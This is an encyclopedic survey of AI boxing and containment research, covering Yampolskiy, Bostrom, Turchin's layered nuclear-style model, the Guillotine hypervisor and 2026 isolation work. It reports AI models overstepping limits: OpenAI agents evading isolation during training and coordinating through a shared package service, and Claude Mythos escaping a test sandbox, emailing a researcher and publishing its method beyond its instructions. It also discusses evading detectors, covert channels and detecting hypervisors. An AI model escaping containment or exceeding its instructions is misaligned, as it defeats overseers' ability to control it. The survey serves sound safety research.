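*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which Yampolskiy published in the same year as his protocol, argues against relying on constraints. He wrote it with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of superintelligence. They trace the idea of boxing to the engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that people could confine superhuman machines and study their outputs safely. They call boxing a "stopgap measure" that may be useful until a superintelligence exists and might fail once one does.

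Their main argument is that if an AI can design its own successor as well as a human engineer could, its safety mechanism has to keep working through thousands of generations without human help. Each generation will be better at getting around any constraint that stands between it and its goal. They conclude that "the AI must want to cooperate". An AI with good goals would help to preserve them, because changing a goal makes the AI less likely to achieve it.

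Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that nobody knew how to build such an AI. The decision theories of the time broke down when a system had to reason about itself, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem might prevent an AI from proving that its successors were safe. A single bug could also invalidate any proof. Designers unsure whether they have given an AI the right goals still have Chalmers's reason for testing it in a box first.

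Readers on LessWrong were also sceptical in 2012, mainly about safe questions and whether operators would keep to them. In their 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk, Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy treated confinement as an external constraint, separate from measures for society and from safe internal design. Bostrom made a similar division in *Superintelligence* (2014) between capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. His four kinds of capability control were boxing, incentives, tripwires and "stunting", which means limiting the AI's intelligence or its access to information. He thought capability control could only be temporary, because people would need motivation selection unless they planned to keep the AI shut away forever. Yampolskiy wrote in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that researchers generally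 agree.

### Release and competition

Even if an AI could not break out of its box, its owners might let it out. Turchin points out that a very well isolated AI would be nearly useless, except perhaps for solving abstract mathematical problems. Its owners would have a strong reason to connect it to the world, and if they did not, a less cautious rival could overtake them. A boxed AI also cannot stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

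Turchin adds that a full containment system might occupy hundreds or thousands of people for years and cost billions of dollars, and that a new kind of AI might then make it obsolete. The system could also lead its owners to run riskier experiments, just as he believes wearing a helmet leads a motorcyclist to ride faster.

Yampolskiy and Fox hoped that institutions could restrain competition. They proposed review boards, like those for medical research, that could restrict or ban projects likely to produce an AGI. Biologists drew up safety rules for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and most followed them even though breaking them could have given them an advantage. The precedent is encouraging, but the commercial rewards for breaking similar rules are probably much larger in AI.

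Turchin mentions Gary Marcus's suggestion of a single international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Without rivals, such a project could use a slow and expensive container. Turchin has also suggested using a less-than-superintelligent AI as a "nanny" to stop other people from building a superintelligence. It would treat the whole outside world as the box, watching computer networks for unusual activity and switching off parts of the internet if necessary. This would require surveillance almost everywhere.

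Babcock and colleagues tried to make containment practical enough for developers to use voluntarily. They also intended it for testing, which partly answers the worry about release. If a company confines a model for three months of tests and then releases it as planned, containment has served its purpose, provided the tests were informative, but the company has lost three months to its competitors.

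A related objection is that debates about whether confinement is feasible can make a working box seem sufficient. Turchin calls boxing a local solution because some developers will neglect it or deliberately refuse to use it. Feasibility still matters, since a government cannot usefully require a container that nobody can build. The objection applies less to Babcock and colleagues, who considered which measures developers would accept.

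Confining every superintelligent AI would not remove the risk of escape. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes aligning several dissimilar superintelligences while they are in separate boxes. It leaves building the boxes to others and acknowledges that using more of them makes at least one escape more likely. If each box had an independent 5% chance of letting its AI escape, ten boxes would give about a 40% chance of at least one escape.

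### The comparison with malware

Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, treated an AGI as a potentially malicious program and asked how well existing defences against such programs would work. The usual defence is antimalware software, which watches other programs and blocks those it identifies as harmful, often using lists of what to allow and forbid. Pittman and colleagues doubt that these fixed rules can contain an AGI, which changes as it gains experience.

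Pittman and colleagues also criticise "stovepiping", which means building and running security tools separately. A firewall might record an odd connection while a sandbox records an unexplained crash. Neither may seem alarming alone, though together they would reveal an attack. Separate tools can also leave gaps that none of them covers, and Pittman and colleagues think an AGI could leak out through these.

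One suggested remedy is to have a narrow AI guard an AGI. The idea is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Both improve by competing. In theory, the contest ends when the second network gives every image a 50% chance of being real. This is useful for making realistic pictures, but a guard that reached the same point could no longer tell a safe output from a harmful one.

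The review reports no experiments, and it describes an AGI "restoring equilibrium" in its container without defining the term precisely enough to test the claim. Its criticism of separate tools is more useful, although it seems to conflict with the usual advice to keep layers independent. Engineers can address this criticism and still keep layers independent if they avoid sharing code, credentials and hardware between layers but send all alarms to the same people.

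Research on containment has a similar problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined five papers on isolating coding agents and six on controlling what they may access. None of the papers compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so developers cannot tell which approach stops a given attack better, or how much they would gain by combining them.

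### Turchin's nuclear model

Turchin's 2021 model combines more than 50 ideas from the literature on AI boxing and arranges them like the defences of a nuclear power plant. A plant's designers keep the chain reaction steady and try to stop it early if it begins to accelerate, rather than trying to build walls that could contain a nuclear explosion.

Some of this protection comes from the physics of the reactor. Most commercial reactors use uranium that is too dilute for a large nuclear explosion, and the steady reaction depends on delayed neutrons, which leave time to respond. If the reaction speeds up, emergency rods drop in to absorb neutrons. If everything else fails, a concrete building, which Chernobyl lacked, and an evacuation zone limit the damage.

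Turchin's AI system has four corresponding levels:

1. The designers choose goals and an architecture that fail safely.
2. Monitors and circuit breakers limit the AI's abilities and stop it if it starts to improve itself or turn against its owners.
3. A box isolates the AI from the outside world.
4. Emergency measures act against an AI that has escaped. For example, a particular string of data could trigger a hidden off switch in its code.

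Turchin therefore puts boxing third. He thinks that people who need the box have most likely already failed, though it might still give them about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI.

Self-improvement is his equivalent of the chain reaction. An AI that is not yet superintelligent can only use methods it can already discover, and it has to hide them from its observers. If it makes a model of itself to experiment on, for instance, its use of computing power more than doubles, and the operators can measure that.

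Operators could make secret planning harder by adding random errors to the AI's calculations. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 500-step escape plan has less than a 1% chance of going perfectly. People could still use such an AI for tasks like proving theorems, where they can discard the wrong answers. The AI could repeat each step to catch its errors, but that would take more computing power.

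Turchin counts around 30 confinement measures that operators could use together. He calculates that if each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is about 4%. This result depends on the failures being independent, but Turchin also cites Yudkowsky's objection that a sufficiently powerful agent would get through every stage.

He concludes that the system might contain an AI of roughly human level but not a superintelligence, and that any container will eventually fail. He therefore advises operators to keep the AI at a safe level and use it sparingly. He guesses that a safe level is the combined ability of about ten people and considers anything above a thousand unsafe. He calls the figure of ten intuitive, and nobody has a reliable way to measure an AI on this scale.

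The nuclear analogy is limited because a superintelligent AI, unlike uranium, could search for weaknesses in its confinement. Turchin also notes that radioactive contamination diminishes with time and distance, whereas an escaped AI would gain resources.

### Yampolskiy's later position

In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox hoped to replace constraints with safe goals. By 2022, Yampolskiy had become more pessimistic and argued that no method could give people full control of advanced AI. He defined the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

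Computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before putting great effort into it, but Yampolskiy could find no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI was solvable. He concentrated on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a method that could control such a system should also work on easier ones. He concluded that people could make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this was not enough when humanity's survival was at stake.

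This argument does not rule out success in easier cases. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves intermediate systems for later work. Babcock and colleagues were mainly concerned with these.

He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against declaring the problem impossible too soon. Such a claim covers every design anyone might ever invent, so a single working design would refute it. The lack of a proof that control is possible is not enough to establish the claim.

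### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) returned to the engineering of confinement in *Guillotine*, which describes a hypervisor (the software that runs and supervises virtual machines) designed for an AI that is actively trying to escape. They knew of no earlier work that covered AI confinement in such detail at the level of computer systems.

The design assumes that the attacker is a finished model already in use. The model may study its sandbox for weaknesses, try to improve itself, and manipulate administrators or hardware technicians. The design does not cover training, when OpenAI's agents began to evade their isolation in 2026.

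On an ordinary processor, a virtual machine and its hypervisor can share cores and caches. Caches are small, fast memories that hold recently used data, and a program in the virtual machine can time its own memory accesses to infer what the hypervisor has been doing. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring that would let the model reach the hypervisor's memory.

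The hypervisor can halt the model's cores, read and change their memory, or run them one instruction at a time. It can also clear their caches in case the model has hidden information there for itself. To limit self-improvement, it prevents the model from creating or altering program code. Mickens and colleagues want to protect the model's weights in the same way.

The model must also ask the hypervisor whenever it wants to use a network, a disk or a graphics processor. It writes the request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor checks it, operates the device and returns the result. A separate detector looks for signs of misbehaviour. Depending on what it finds, the system can move between six levels of isolation:

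| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs |
| Severed | The model loses all contact with devices, but people can still examine it |
| Offline | The machine loses power, and its cables disconnect |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so staff must replace them before a restart |
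| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the hardware |

At least five of the seven administrators must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. An AI therefore has to win over five of them either to loosen the isolation or to block a vote to tighten it. As with any panel of gatekeepers, the vote gives less protection against a more persuasive AI. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot loosen it, and the machine goes offline if it loses contact with the administrators' console.

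Mickens and colleagues also want governments to require dangerous models to run on such systems, with inspectors to check the hardware. Companies that comply would face less legal liability if their AI still caused harm. The requirement addresses the problem of competition because rivals under the same law would bear the same costs, though a company in another country might not.

To stop models from improving one another, a Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself to other computers and refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors. Two models might still communicate through an ordinary computer that both can reach. OpenAI's agents did something similar through a shared package service.

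Some of these protections do not depend on how intelligent the model is. If the engineers really left out a wire, for example, the model cannot send a signal along it. The detector is weaker, because a clever model might misbehave in a way that the detector does not recognise. Mickens and colleagues include it among the parts that people have to trust, but leave its design open.

Graphics processors also make Guillotine's hypervisor harder to verify. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small, with a mathematical proof that its code is correct, which researchers have achieved for systems such as seL4. But it has to operate the graphics processors, whose drivers are very large. Engineers would have to verify the drivers as well, or find a safe way to separate them from the rest of the hypervisor's code.

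A model may also be able to detect that it is running under a hypervisor. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) argues that no hypervisor can be completely indistinguishable from a real machine while adding no delay, and extends the result to sandboxes and containers. This is a limited problem for Guillotine, which aims to hide how the hypervisor works.

The proposal received some favourable publicity. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, called it interesting because many AI safety policies lack robust technical means of enforcement. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, compared it to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

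Schneier's readers were more doubtful. One asked how people could secure computers against an AI when they could not secure them against human hackers. Another argued that any useful channel has enough redundancy to hide a covert one, and expected the design to help only in the very short term. A third predicted that people would eventually let the AI run the cage out of laziness.

The most detailed criticism comes from Edera, a company that sells hypervisors and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, Edera praises the idea of a simpler hypervisor for AI but warns that checking every exchange with a graphics processor could slow the model considerably. *Guillotine* includes no measurements of this slowdown. Edera also notes that each new type of model might need its own detector.

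The strongest objection is that many AI agents have permission to change software or manage servers, so they can do harm without escaping. Even an isolated model could influence people through a convincing email. Guillotine can record and block such messages, but only if a person or another system recognises the danger.

Edera also doubts that a threat that would require destroying data centres is realistic. The break-ins of 2026 make a hostile or uncontrolled agent seem less far-fetched, although none of them required destroying a data centre.

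Whether Guillotine could run on existing computers is also in dispute. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different system for controlling agents, states that Guillotine runs on ordinary hardware and that special chips are a later goal. Mickens and colleagues, however, require special chips because ordinary ones do not separate the model from the hypervisor the way they want.

### What isolation is for in 2026

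By 2026, researchers were applying the assumption of a hostile AI to the agents that people already use. *Airlock* (2026) treats every agent as potentially malicious because training does not guarantee that an AI will behave well. It protects the supervising program with confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. This is meant to preserve the rules and logs even if an agent takes over both its sandbox and the underlying operating system. The protection depends on the security of that hardware.

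*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) responds to a test that April, in which Anthropic asked Claude Mythos to try to escape a hardened sandbox. The model got out, then went beyond its instructions by emailing a researcher and publishing its method on public websites. Anthropic had not explained how the escape worked. The paper argues that, whatever the flaw was, developers should mathematically verify a sandbox's code before putting a model inside.

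OpenAI now treats containment as one safeguard among several. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published after the attack on Hugging Face, announces stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It also cites early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new containment is meant to stop unreleased systems from taking unauthorised actions online, and the safety measures add substantially to the cost of development.

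This kind of isolation covers the period before a company knows how a model will behave, and does not assume that the model will stay confined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's alignment. They also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

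Isolation also helps researchers collect evidence. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI systems "under bounded risk", with ways to monitor them, intervene and record what happens. The results apply only to the conditions the sandbox reproduces, so a robot controller that behaves well in a simulated warehouse may still fail in a real one.

In company safety policies, containment often means restricting people's access to the model. The definition in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) consists largely of information security measures, such as isolated storage for weights and programmes against insider threats. For risks of losing control, it also covers containing an AI agent itself. The evaluation scored Anthropic's containment measures at 40%, partly because Anthropic's policy described the safeguards for its latest models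 through general outcomes and examples rather than precise requirements. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.
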